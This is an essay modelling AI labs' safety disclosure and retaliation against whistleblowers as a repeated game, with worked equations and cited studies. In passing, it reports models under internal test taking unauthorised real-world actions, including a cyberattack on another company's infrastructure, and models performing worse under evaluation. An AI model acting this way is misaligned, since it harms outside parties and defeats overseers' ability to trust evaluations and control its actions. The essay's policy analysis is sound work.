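# Disclosure and retaliation as a repeated game between AI labs, their staff and the public

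## The players, what each knows, and what each can do

Only a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. These companies run the tests that show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. They also usually see accidents first, and they decide how much of this to disclose. Governments, journalists and the public depend on what the companies publish and what employees are willing to reveal. Employees who speak out can lose their jobs or valuable company shares.

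Because the situation recurs, an employee deciding this year whether to report a failed safety test has seen what happened to the colleague who reported one last year, and the next employee will see what happens this time. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, offers tools for analyzing such decisions.

### Labs, staff and overseers

A lab is a company that develops frontier AI models. It chooses what to test for and what to publish. When an employee reports a problem, the lab can fix it, ignore it or punish the employee. Retaliation means any harm, from dismissal to loss of equity, that a lab does to someone for reporting or disclosing something.

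Labs want revenue and a lead over their rivals. By September 2026, Anthropic was preparing a share listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI one at more than $1 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Competition also discourages caution. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, while many of the harms that testing might prevent would fall on third parties.

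But a lab also has selfish reasons to hear bad news. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* compares good internal reporting to a pressure valve, since managers can deal with a problem early and a worried employee is less likely to take documents to a newspaper. According to the same article, executives fear an unmanageable company and staff who give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. So a lab would ideally learn everything its employees know and control who else learns it.

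Staff are a lab's current and former employees and contractors who hold non-public information about risk. They can keep quiet, complain inside the company, go to an authority, talk to a reporter, or resign and speak in public. Pay and shares tie them to the company's success, but some of them also believe that the product could kill a great many people. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would behave as responsibly. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and did not resign, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more worried. Staying silent to keep their influence inside the lab can look like the responsible choice to staff who accept this reasoning about the race.

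Outsiders have few ways to learn of a lab's wrongdoing except from its staff. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90% of cases the whistleblower worked for the organisation that had done wrong.

An overseer is anyone outside the lab who can act on information: a regulator, legislator, court, evaluator, journalist or member of the public. Their powers are very unequal. Some regulators can demand documents and impose fines, whereas a journalist can publish and a customer can stop paying. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models oversight where formal regulation is missing. Over consecutive rounds, journalists check whether developers take safety precautions, then report to users, who adopt or refuse the product.

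Overseers want accurate warnings early enough to act on, but they also have other interests. The reporter who wrote the Transformer article concedes that journalists benefit when AI companies ignore internal complaints, because frustrated employees then turn to the press.

### Why the information is lopsided

The company that builds a model produces most of the evidence about its dangers. Developers know what data they trained the model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they never disclose much of this. Outsiders can't easily recreate the evidence, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The companies also have more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell.

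Those in-house systems are the hardest to see. A product on the market generates user complaints, academic studies and press coverage. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a system used only inside a company generates none of these, although it may run with weaker safeguards and have access to the company's own code. They add that an agency generally has to know that a system exists, and roughly what it can do, before it can establish that the law covers it and demand the details. Laws that California and New York adopted in 2025 try to address this with quarterly confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks that large developers find in their internal use of models. But the agency doesn't receive the underlying data, and neither law gives it an independent way to check the summaries.

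Incidents follow the same pattern. Nolan reported that in 2026 models under internal test at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. An outside victim might notice an attack like that, but if a model misbehaves within the lab's own network, the only witnesses may be the few employees who read the logs. Security lapses can be just as hard for outsiders to see. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether leading developers use known protections against model theft, such as monitoring for disloyal insiders. It also cites a 2024 index that gave 14 major developers an average score of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

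The lab's own knowledge is limited, though. Many tests measure a capability badly, and some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. An employee with an alarming result therefore has inconclusive evidence, which colleagues may honestly interpret differently. Outsiders can't easily tell that kind of disagreement from concealment.

Whistleblower law fits this situation poorly because much of it protects only people who report lawbreaking. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a hypothetical case in which safety tests show that a model, with a little effort to get around its safeguards, gives extremely effective help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests warns the government. If the release broke no law, California's general whistleblower statute would not protect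 that employee. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a lab might also violate its own published safety policy without breaking any law. In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California has since enacted a narrower protection specific to AI.

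### What labs have good reason to keep secret

Full openness is the wrong standard for judging any arrangement. Labs own trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because others lack it and that the company makes reasonable efforts to protect. The most valuable are often the model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's permission. LawAI argues that if the law protected every employee disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's weights by hiring one person with access to them, and developers would have less reason to invest in research. Some technical details are also dangerous to release, such as a precise account of how a model helped to design a pathogen, which would help others who wanted to do the same.

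Giving everything to a regulator in confidence solves only part of the problem. Kwon and Casper accept that companies can reasonably fear a security breach at the agency, or a public-records law that forces it to release the files. Even the staff who wrote the 2024 letter agreed that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should raise concerns through it first.

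Deciding who should receive which information eases much of the conflict. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the public can safely have general facts about a risk, especially one that researchers have already demonstrated in other models. Details of a specific weakness should go first to those who can repair it. Publishing what competitors already know does a lab little harm, and sensitive commercial information can go to a government that keeps it secure. These rules are sensible, but the lab is the first to apply them, and it has an interest in the outcome. A company that won't describe its training data may be protecting intellectual property or hiding its use of unlicensed material, and outsiders can't tell which.

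### The vocabulary of repeated games

In a repeated game, players face the same strategic interaction many times, so a choice today can be rewarded or punished later. For example, an employee whose manager buried her last safety report may keep the next one to herself. Repetition also lets players build reputations. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on how AI systems convey uncertainty to users, credits Kreps and Wilson (1982) and Milgrom and Roberts (1982) with the insight that a player may imitate a particular type of person or firm while others are unsure which type they face. A lab indifferent to safety might therefore treat its first whistleblowers well only to pass for a lab that cares about safety.

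An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. It can be a bad outcome. For example, if a lab ignores all reports and its staff never make any, no employee gains by being the first to speak, and the lab gains nothing by opening a complaints office, because staff would not use it.

The discount factor, usually written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a player values the next period relative to this one. A benefit worth 1 in every period, starting now, has a total present value of

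1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1 / (1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9 the total is 10, and with δ = 0.5 it is 2. A lab whose managers think mainly about next month's product launch has a low δ, so the goodwill of its staff three years from now counts for little in its decisions. δ can also reflect the chance that the game ends, so an employee who already plans to leave may care little about a manager's displeasure.

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and the recipient cannot check, such as a chief executive's assurance that safety comes first. Economists trace its formal study to a 1982 model by Crawford and Sobel in which an informed sender advises an uninformed receiver. Cheap talk can still carry information if the sender and receiver want similar things, but it carries less as their interests diverge.

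Hard evidence is information that the recipient can verify, such as a test result that an outside evaluator can reproduce on the lab's model. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) warns that AI firms can have an incentive to maximise the cues that make a product seem trustworthy, rather than supply anything a user could verify. Whether information counts as hard evidence depends partly on who receives it. A spreadsheet of test scores may be hard evidence to an evaluator with access to the model, but a newspaper reader has to take it on trust.

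### The routes information can take

Staff can raise a concern inside the lab or take it outside. An internal report goes to managers, a committee or the board. A sanctioned channel is any route that law or company policy permits and protects, so a company hotline can be a sanctioned channel for internal reports. A leak is a disclosure to outsiders that the lab has not authorised.

| Route | Who controls it | Who bears the cost | Can the recipient check the content? |
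|---|---|---|---|
| Lab publication | The lab, within legal reporting duties | The lab, since rivals and critics read it too | Seldom; summaries usually come without raw data |
| Internal report | Staff start it; the lab decides what follows | The employee, in standing and perhaps career | Yes, because the lab holds the records |
| Sanctioned channel | Whoever wrote the law or policy | The employee if protection fails; the lab if an inquiry follows | Often, if the recipient can demand records |
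| Leak | The employee and the journalist or other recipient | The employee first, then the lab | Partly, if documents come with it |
| Resignation statement | The departing employee, within contract limits | The departing employee, in pay and access | The departure, yes; the reasons, rarely |
| Outside evaluation | The lab grants access; the evaluator runs the tests | The lab in time and exposure; the evaluator if access ends | Yes, as far as access allows |

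Developers deliberately release most of what outsiders learn about their practices, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Many companies formally have internal reporting channels, but the staff meant to use them may not trust them. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a 2025 appeal by campaigners, draws on interviews in which many lab insiders did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system.

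Going around the company is riskier for the individual. In autumn 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had violated its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Staff who resign first can't be dismissed, but secrecy agreements can still bind them. Saunders (2024) told a US Senate committee that he left OpenAI because he lost faith that it would make responsible decisions on its own about AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work). David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in 2026 and published his reasons in The Atlantic (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). Statements like these give the public an informed person's judgement, but usually little that it could test.

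Outside evaluators can supply the missing test, but they need the lab's cooperation. Some companies' terms of service have prohibited independent safety research, so a researcher who exposed a flaw risked a ban or legal action.

In the experience of Transformer's reporter, whistleblowers usually raise a concern informally first, often more than once, and almost all then try an official channel without success before approaching the media or legislators. By the time a story reaches a newspaper, the company has usually had several chances to deal with the concern in private.

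## A basic model: when a lab gains by listening to its staff

A company that receives an unwelcome safety report can address it or suppress it. Which is better for the company depends largely on what its staff do next. The model below is an illustration made for this text, with invented numbers. Real numbers would be hard to find, since few empirical studies of whistleblowing exist, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*.

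### The lab's calculation

The model is divided into periods, such as quarters of a year. In each period, an employee finds a problem and reports it internally. The lab gains a benefit b from reading the report, because it learns of the problem before its customers or the newspapers do. The lab then decides whether to honour the report, which means fixing the problem and leaving the employee unharmed. If it does, it loses h in delays and engineering time. If it suppresses the report or retaliates, it avoids this loss.

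Suppression hurts the lab from the next period on. Staff stop reporting internally, so the lab loses b. In each period, somebody leaks with probability q, and the lab then loses L through lost customers, legal bills and political trouble. The lab also spends s on tighter secrecy, such as locking colleagues out of each other's files.

A lab that honours every report earns b − h in each period. With a discount factor of δ, the total is

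(b − h) + δ(b − h) + δ²(b − h) + … = (b − h) / (1 − δ).

A lab that suppresses today's report has already read it, so it keeps b this period and pays no h. Afterwards it loses qL + s in every period:

b − δ(qL + s) − δ²(qL + s) − … = b − δ(qL + s) / (1 − δ).

Honouring is at least as good as suppressing when

(b − h) / (1 − δ) ≥ b − δ(qL + s) / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

b − h ≥ b − δb − δ(qL + s),

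and cancelling b and changing signs leaves

h ≤ δ(b + qL + s).

Suppose b = 2, h = 6, q = 0.2, L = 20 and s = 1. The sum in brackets is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, so the lab honours reports if δ is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. Repairs cost the lab 4 more per period than the warnings are worth, but it makes them because it would lose 5 per period under distrust. Suppression saves 6 today but leaves the lab worse off by 1 in every later period, which deters only a patient management.

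The threat of leaks is essential here. If a gag contract cuts q to 0.05, the sum falls to 4, and no discount factor is high enough to make the lab listen. The lab would then lose 4 per period by honouring reports and only 2 by living with distrust. With the other numbers unchanged, q has to exceed 0.15 before even the most patient lab will listen. Customers and regulators can also weaken the threat by reacting little to leaks. If L falls to 10 as a result, the sum is 5 and the lab again suppresses reports.

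In the model, every report costs the lab the same amount to act on. In practice, most problems are probably cheap to fix, but a few would delay a major product. With δ = 0.9, future trust is worth 0.9/0.1 × 1 = 9 to the lab. The lab therefore acts on routine reports that cost 6, but gains by burying an unexpected one that costs 12. So a good record on small complaints is weak evidence of how a lab will handle the most important ones.

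### Short horizons

Labs may not expect the game to continue. Suppose a lab's managers value the next period at 0.95 of this one, and the game has a 20% chance of ending each period, perhaps because a rival wins the race or a buyer takes over the company. The effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The right-hand side of the condition is 0.76 × 7 = 5.32, less than the 6 that the lab loses by honouring, so the lab suppresses. With the other numbers unchanged, cooperation survives only if the chance of the game ending is below about 10% per period.

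A race can also do damage by raising h, since each week of delay then sets the lab back further. At h = 7, the lab would have to value the future exactly as much as the present to gain by listening. The belief Coxon described among Anthropic's staff, that they must get there first, can therefore undermine internal reporting in two ways.

A known final date is worse than an uncertain one. In the last period the lab has no future trust to protect, so it suppresses reports. Staff foresee this and don't report, whatever the lab did before. The lab's conduct in the second-to-last period therefore can't affect the last, so it suppresses reports then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the classic case, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players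 gains by cheating although both would do better if neither did. With a fixed final round, the only equilibrium is to cheat in every round.

Fudenberg and Maskin themselves note that experiments and anecdotes suggest people do cooperate when the number of rounds is large but finite. Cooperation is also possible in theory if players still have something to lose in the last round. Benoît and Krishna (1998) treat finite and infinite games in a single model, and their earlier work showed that a finite game can support cooperation if the game played in each round has more than one equilibrium, because players can then reward or punish each other at the end by choosing between them. For a lab, a liability that continues after a sale might serve a similar purpose.

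There is fairly good experimental evidence that people cooperate more when a game is likely to continue. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had people play prisoner's dilemmas in which a random draw decided whether there would be another round. People cooperated four times as often when the chance of another round was 75% as they did in games played once.

### Whether anyone would go outside

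So far q has been a fixed number, but it comes from decisions by frightened people. An employee whose internal report has failed will go outside only if

p × v > r,

where p is the chance that disclosure changes anything, v is what that change is worth to the employee, and r is the expected retaliation. Someone who puts v at 50 and p at 0.1 expects a benefit of 5, and will speak if r is 4. If p drops to 0.05, the benefit is 2.5 and the same person keeps quiet. A lab can lower q by raising r, so retaliation that looks like spite may be an investment in later silence.

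The chance of a leak also depends on how many people know about the problem. Suppose four people know, and each independently has a 5.4% chance of leaking in a given period. The chance that at least one leaks is about 20%, the value of q in the first example. If only one person knows, q is 5.4%, and the lab has no reason to listen at any discount factor. On these numbers, the problems that are easiest to hide are those that only one or two people can see in the logs of an internal system.

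The option of reporting outside also affects whether staff report inside at all. Iwasaki (2018), in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, models an employee who foresees a corporate crime and can tell the compliance department. The firm then decides whether to commit the crime, and if it does, the employee can report it to a regulator and claim a reward. When the reward is too small to make reporting to the regulator worthwhile, the firm commits the crime whether or not anyone has reported internally, so employees have little reason to do so. A larger reward makes the threat of an external report credible, and internal reports become more common. Beyond a certain point, however, employees would give up too much money by letting the firm correct itself, and internal reports fall to zero.

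Internal reporting did not collapse in this way under the American reward programmes that Iwasaki cites. Of 22 employees who sued pharmaceutical companies on the government's behalf, 18 had first reported internally, as had 96 of 107 in a broader survey. Iwasaki suggests this is because regulators demand stronger proof than compliance departments do, and conscientious employees don't want the harm to grow while they collect it. The figures leave out everyone whose employer fixed the problem, so they probably understate how often employees report internally first.

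The basic model also assumes that staff leak only after the lab has suppressed something. Suppose instead that a listening lab still suffers leaks with probability q₀ per period. The condition becomes

h ≤ δ(b + (q − q₀)L + s),

because good behaviour now prevents only some of the leaks. With q₀ = 0.05 and the original numbers, the sum is 6, so the lab would need a δ of 1. A few indiscriminate leaks thus remove the incentive that conditional leaks create. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2014) reaches a related conclusion about courts. In that model a whistleblower can make lower courts more obedient to a higher one, but whistleblowing is most informative when it is rare, and too much of it reduces compliance.

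### Silence is an equilibrium too

Meeting the condition makes an honest arrangement possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual silence, in which the lab ignores reports and staff make none, remains an equilibrium at any discount factor. It also makes the punishment in the model believable. Once staff expect to be ignored, not reporting is their best choice, so they can punish the lab without hurting themselves. Fudenberg and Maskin credit this kind of punishment, a permanent return to the single-round equilibrium, to the economist James Friedman.

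An outcome is individually rational if it gives each player more than the worst payoff the others can force on that player. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that any such outcome can be an equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game if the players are patient enough. In the proof, everyone follows the agreed pattern until somebody breaks it, and the others then hold the offender to that worst payoff. A patient player loses more from this punishment than they gain by breaking the pattern.

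The others must also be willing to carry out the punishment, even though it may hurt them. Fudenberg and Maskin dealt with this for players who discount the future. In their two-player version, both sides punish for a fixed number of periods and then return to cooperation. For more players, they add a condition that lets the group reward those who punished.

Many other equilibria lie between full honesty and silence, and some are rather unattractive. In one, the lab honours every second report, and staff put up with it because the alternative is having no reports honoured. With the original numbers, this lab needs a δ of only about 0.55, since it makes repairs half as often but would lose just as much trust if it broke the bargain. So a lab too impatient to honour all reports might keep up a partial bargain, and a patient lab would prefer one if it could get it. Patience alone doesn't determine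 how good the bargain is for staff or the public.

The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches", as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, recall. They pooled 15 experimental papers, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices, to see what people do when theory allows almost anything. From these data they estimated how often players would cooperate in the first round, for one typical set of payoffs:

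| Chance of another round | First repeated game | Fifteenth repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 81% |

Beginners barely respond to how long the game is likely to last, but experienced players respond strongly. Even among experienced players, cooperation became common only where it was a good bet for a player unsure what the other would do. Students playing for small sums are a poor stand-in for engineers with stock options, but the same caution probably applies to labs. Few employees have ever tested how their lab responds to a serious report, so most are in something like a beginner's position, and a lab that only just meets the model's condition may still receive no reports.

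### When an honoured report looks ignored

Staff often can't tell what happened to a report. The lab may have fixed the problem confidentially, or examined the complaint in good faith and found it mistaken. A colleague who left soon after complaining may have left for another reason.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this difficulty in cartels. Each member has agreed to limit its output but can see only the market price. A low price may mean that another member is cheating, or merely that demand is weak. In the paper's solution, all members raise output for a set time whenever the price falls below a trigger level, then return to the agreement. No member cheats in equilibrium, yet price wars still break out whenever demand is low enough. The members have to carry out these price wars even if they are sure that nobody cheated, because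 otherwise cheating would be profitable.

The same thing can happen between an honest lab and its staff. Let e be the probability that an honoured report looks suppressed, and suppose that staff never forgive. The condition is then

h ≤ δ(1 − e)(b + qL + s).

The chance of a misunderstanding, e, works like an extra chance that the game ends. With δ = 0.9 and no errors, the right-hand side is 6.3 and the lab honours reports. With one misreading in twenty (e = 0.05), it falls to 5.985, just under the 6 that the lab gives up by honouring a report, so the lab stops even though both sides wanted the arrangement. Telling the reporter what the company did about the complaint lowers e and is one of the easier ways to keep reports coming.

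### Reputations for listening and for toughness

Staff may also be unsure what kind of lab they work for. The standard analysis of such uncertainty, *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), concerns a monopolist that faces a series of possible competitors, one market at a time. In the main example, a newcomer gains 0.5 if the monopolist gives way and loses 0.5 if the monopolist fights. Entry deprives the monopolist of the profit it would otherwise have had, and fighting costs it a further 1. The backward argument from a known last round implies that the monopolist never fights and everyone enters.

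Kreps and Wilson added a small probability that the monopolist enjoys fighting. An ordinary monopolist then has a reason to fight early challengers, because it wants later ones to take it for the aggressive type. If it gives way once, it loses that reputation permanently. With n markets still to come, a newcomer stays out if the probability it assigns to the aggressive type exceeds 0.5 to the power n. For n = 10 that threshold is 1 in 1,024, so a probability of one in a thousand is enough to keep newcomers out.

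If the newcomer in the model is an employee thinking of leaking, the model explains why a lab might retaliate even when doing so harms the lab more than the leak did: punishing the first leaker may deter the next ten. If staff also want to defend a reputation for speaking whatever the consequences, the closest parallel is Kreps and Wilson's second model, in which both sides are unsure of each other. Its equilibrium resembles a price war, in that each side keeps fighting at a loss in the hope that the other will give in first.

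By the same reasoning, even an indifferent lab can sustain a reputation for listening, as long as staff think their managers might sincerely care about safety. Written rules can contribute to this impression. *Public Disclosure, Private Revelation or Silence* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2008) models a manager's whistleblowing policy as a set of penalties from which employees can also infer how willing the manager is to fix what they report.

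Staff at a lab that has behaved well so far can't be sure this will continue, because a lab that is only imitating a good one will stop when it no longer benefits. In Kreps and Wilson's game, the ordinary monopolist begins to give way in the last few markets, and if it discounts the future heavily enough, it gives way at the first challenge. So if a company treats whistleblowers well in its early years, that is a poor guide to how it will act just before a sale, or before a model that its managers think will decide the race.

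### Turnover, divided companies and forgiveness

The basic model treats the staff as one player who remembers everything, but people leave, and newcomers never saw the suppressed report. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) shows that one lasting player can still cooperate with a succession of partners who each play once, if every partner knows the whole history. In the paper's example, cooperation also depends on the order of moves. It works if the short-lived partner moves first, because the lasting player can respond to bad conduct at once, but fails if the partner moves second. Internal reporting has the favourable order, since the employee speaks first and the lab then responds.

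The model's demanding assumption is that staff remember how the lab treated earlier reports. Suppose that after a suppression there is a 10% chance in each period of distrust that the workforce forgets and starts reporting again. With δ = 0.9, the expected loss from distrust falls from 9 to 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, which is less than the 6 the lab saves by suppressing. Secrecy about past cases therefore helps a lab both by hiding the original problem and by keeping new employees from learning how it treated the last person who complained.

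The interests of a lab's managers may also differ from the lab's own. The manager who receives a report may bear the whole cost of a delay this quarter and leave before any leak. In a model of British hospitals, *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) finds that managers decline reports if their tenure is short enough. *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990) suggests a possible remedy, using a model in which a firm's name carries a reputation that outlasts its owners. Each short-lived owner buys the name, gains 1 by honouring customers' trust or 2 by abusing it, and can resell the name only if its reputation is intact. Owners do better by honouring trust as long as the name sells for more than 1. Similarly, executives who hold shares might protect a lab's reputation with staff beyond their own time there. But this works only if investors can see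 how the lab treats complaints and care about it.

Protecting whistleblowers has a drawback for the lab that h may not capture. In *Whistleblowing*, Ting (2008) models public agencies and finds that this protection can weaken managers' ability to get effort from employees. This may be part of why a lab hesitates to promise protection, along with any wish to hide things.

Permanent distrust is probably the least realistic assumption, and it is stronger than necessary. With the original numbers and δ = 0.9, staff distrust has to last at least 11 periods to deter suppression, which is nearly three years if a period is a quarter.

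People in experiments are often quicker to forgive than that, particularly when they know that mistakes happen. In Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the main versions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, players kept cooperating 63–77% of the time right after a partner's first apparent betrayal, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. The successful strategies involved waiting for a second or third offence before retaliating, and many also involved giving the partner another chance later. FORRT's entry on the study, in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication.

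Such patience protects an honest lab. If staff react only to two apparent suppressions in a row, and misread one honoured report in twenty, a pair of honoured reports sets off a breakdown only once in 400 times. But patience also lets a dishonest lab that guesses the rule bury every second report, and provoke the leaks only when staff misread one of the reports it honoured.

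## What outsiders can infer from a lab's statements, its silence and public resignations

In the basic model, a leak hurts a lab only because outsiders react to it. But customers, legislators and regulators rarely see what staff see. They have to judge a lab by its public statements, by the test results it publishes or withholds, and occasionally by the word of an employee who quits in protest. How much they can learn from each depends largely on how much the lab or the employee would lose by misleading them.

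### Assurances that outsiders can't check

An assurance that safety comes first is cheap talk. In the classic model, Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a model's safety can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The lab knows the value. An overseer wants to place exactly that much trust in the model, and the lab wants d more. If the overseer believed the lab's exact figures, the lab would inflate each of them by d. An overseer who knew this would subtract d, the lab would inflate further, and exact figures would soon become uninformative. Vague statements, which give only a range, can stay informative because a lab that exaggerates has to claim a much higher range, and may end up with more trust than it wants to answer for after an accident.

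Suppose the lab wants d = 0.1 more trust than its model merits, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the trust the model gets and the trust that side wants, as in a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. Then at most two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", are credible. The overseer responds by setting trust at the average of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A lab at exactly 0.3 wants trust of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it is indifferent between the messages. Labs below 0.3 prefer the first message and labs above 0.3 prefer the second, so no lab has a reason to lie.

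Each range is wider than the one below it by 4d, and the number of ranges, N, has to satisfy

2N(N − 1)d < 1.

The lab can convey seven levels of safety when d = 0.01 and three when d = 0.05. When d is 0.25 or more, it can convey only one, so its statements give the overseer no information. Higher levels cover wider ranges of safety, so the overseer learns least about the models the lab rates most highly.

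A lab in a commercial race may want as much trust as it can get, whatever the truth, which is worse for the overseer. According to the MIT lecture, if a sender's preferences don't depend on the facts, in equilibrium it must be indifferent between all the messages it sends. A lab that always prefers more trust can be indifferent only if every message earns it the same amount, so the overseer has to ignore what the lab says.

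Some public statements are riskier to lie in than others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to information that nobody can falsify, with lies that carry a penalty in between. A chief executive's remark in an interview is close to cheap talk. A sentence in a share prospectus is further along the range, since a company that deceives its investors may be penalized.

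### Why silence ought to be bad news

Test results that outsiders can check are different, because a lab can withhold them but can't change them. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, withholding verifiable information doesn't benefit whoever holds it.

Suppose every lab has a safety score between 0 and 1, and outsiders assume that a lab which publishes nothing has an average score of 0.5. Every lab above 0.5 then publishes. Outsiders realise that the silent labs are all below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too. The average of the rest falls to 0.125, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a lab with the worst possible score has no reason to publish. If unravelling worked for AI labs, outsiders could treat any missing safety result as a terrible one, and governments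 would have little need to require publication.

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) give the two main conditions for full disclosure: the firm always has the information and outsiders know that it does, and disclosure doesn't lower the firm's payoff. Neither condition fits AI labs very well. Suppose results are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and publishing lowers a lab's payoff by 0.05, perhaps because rivals learn something from the test. A lab whose result y is at the cut-off for publishing gets y − 0.05 if it publishes and y/2 if it joins the silent labs. These are equal at y = 0.1, so the worst 10% of results stay hidden, even though everybody knows that each lab has a result.

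### When the lab may have nothing to show

The other condition fails if the lab may not have run the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explains why managers hold back information that would move their firm's share price but wouldn't help its competitors. Outsiders can't tell managers who are hiding bad news from those who have no news, and managers without news can't prove that they have none.

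Let t be the probability that a lab holds a result, and let scores again be uniform between 0 and 1. Labs publish scores above a cut-off y and withhold the rest. A lab exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way, so y has to equal the average score that outsiders expect from a silent lab:

y = [(1 − t) × 0.5 + t × y × y/2] / [(1 − t) + t × y].

The 0.5 is the expected score of a lab without a result, and y/2 is the average among labs that are hiding one. Multiplying out gives

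ty² + 2(1 − t)y − (1 − t) = 0.

With t = 0.9 this is 0.9y² + 0.2y − 0.1 = 0, and y is about 0.24, so labs hide the worst 24% of their results. Silence is still suspicious, since about two-thirds of silent labs are hiding a bad score. But the other third, which have nothing to hide, raise the group's average enough that labs with bad scores do better by staying silent.

The cut-off depends heavily on t. If outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a lab ran the test, the lab can hide the worst 41% of results. If they are 99% sure, it can hide only the worst 9%. Outside verification that a test took place therefore makes labs publish more, even if the verifier never reveals the score.

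Real labs have more options than this. They decide which tests to run, and managers who expect a bad score may not commission the test, so t is partly the lab's own choice. A lab that runs ten tests can also publish only the three most flattering results. Both practices make it harder for outsiders to work out what a gap in a safety report means.

### How leaks change the meaning of silence

Labs may publish less when leaks are common, even though leaks expose some of what they withhold. *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2020) shows this effect for firms in a model where a third party, such as a stock analyst or a journalist, sometimes discovers and publishes a firm's information.

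Let g be the chance that a hidden result leaks in full, and assume for now that outsiders never discover a result the lab doesn't have. After a leak, outsiders know the score, just as if the lab had published it. The lab's choice therefore matters only when nothing leaks, and in that case outsiders think it more likely that there was nothing to leak. The equation becomes

y = [(1 − t) × 0.5 + t(1 − g) × y × y/2] / [(1 − t) + t(1 − g) × y].

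With t = 0.9 and g = 0.5, this reduces to 0.45y² + 0.2y − 0.1 = 0, and y is about 0.30. The lab now withholds the worst 30% instead of the worst 24%, because silence has become less suspicious. But half of what it withholds comes out, so only 15% stays hidden. Outsiders are better informed on balance, and the average squared error in their estimate of a lab's score drops from 0.0192 to 0.0164. Frenkel and colleagues prove that this improvement holds generally in their model, even where leaks reduce voluntary disclosure.

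So far the lab has lost nothing by being caught. Suppose now that it pays a penalty C when a hidden result leaks, and call the average score of silent labs P. At the cut-off,

y = (1 − g)P + g(y − C),

which gives

y = P − C × g/(1 − g).

With g = 0.5 and C = 0.1, the cut-off is about 0.21, lower than it was without any leaks.

| Situation (t = 0.9) | Lab withholds | Stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No leaks | Worst 24% | 24% |
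| Half of hidden results leak, no penalty | Worst 30% | 15% |
| Half leak, penalty of 0.1 | Worst 21% | 10% |

Evidence from the stock market fits the prediction that companies disclose less when outsiders are more likely to discover the information themselves. Two studies cited by Frenkel and colleagues found that companies issued more forecasts of their own earnings after analysts stopped following them because of brokerage mergers or closures. In one of the studies, the extra forecasts made up for only part of the loss, as the model predicts. This is only indirect evidence about labs, because analysts who write regular reports are not much like engineers who leak once.

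When independent researchers mostly find flaws that a lab has missed, their work can instead lead the lab to publish more. If they find nothing for a while, it becomes more likely that the lab has information and is hiding it, so its silence looks worse.

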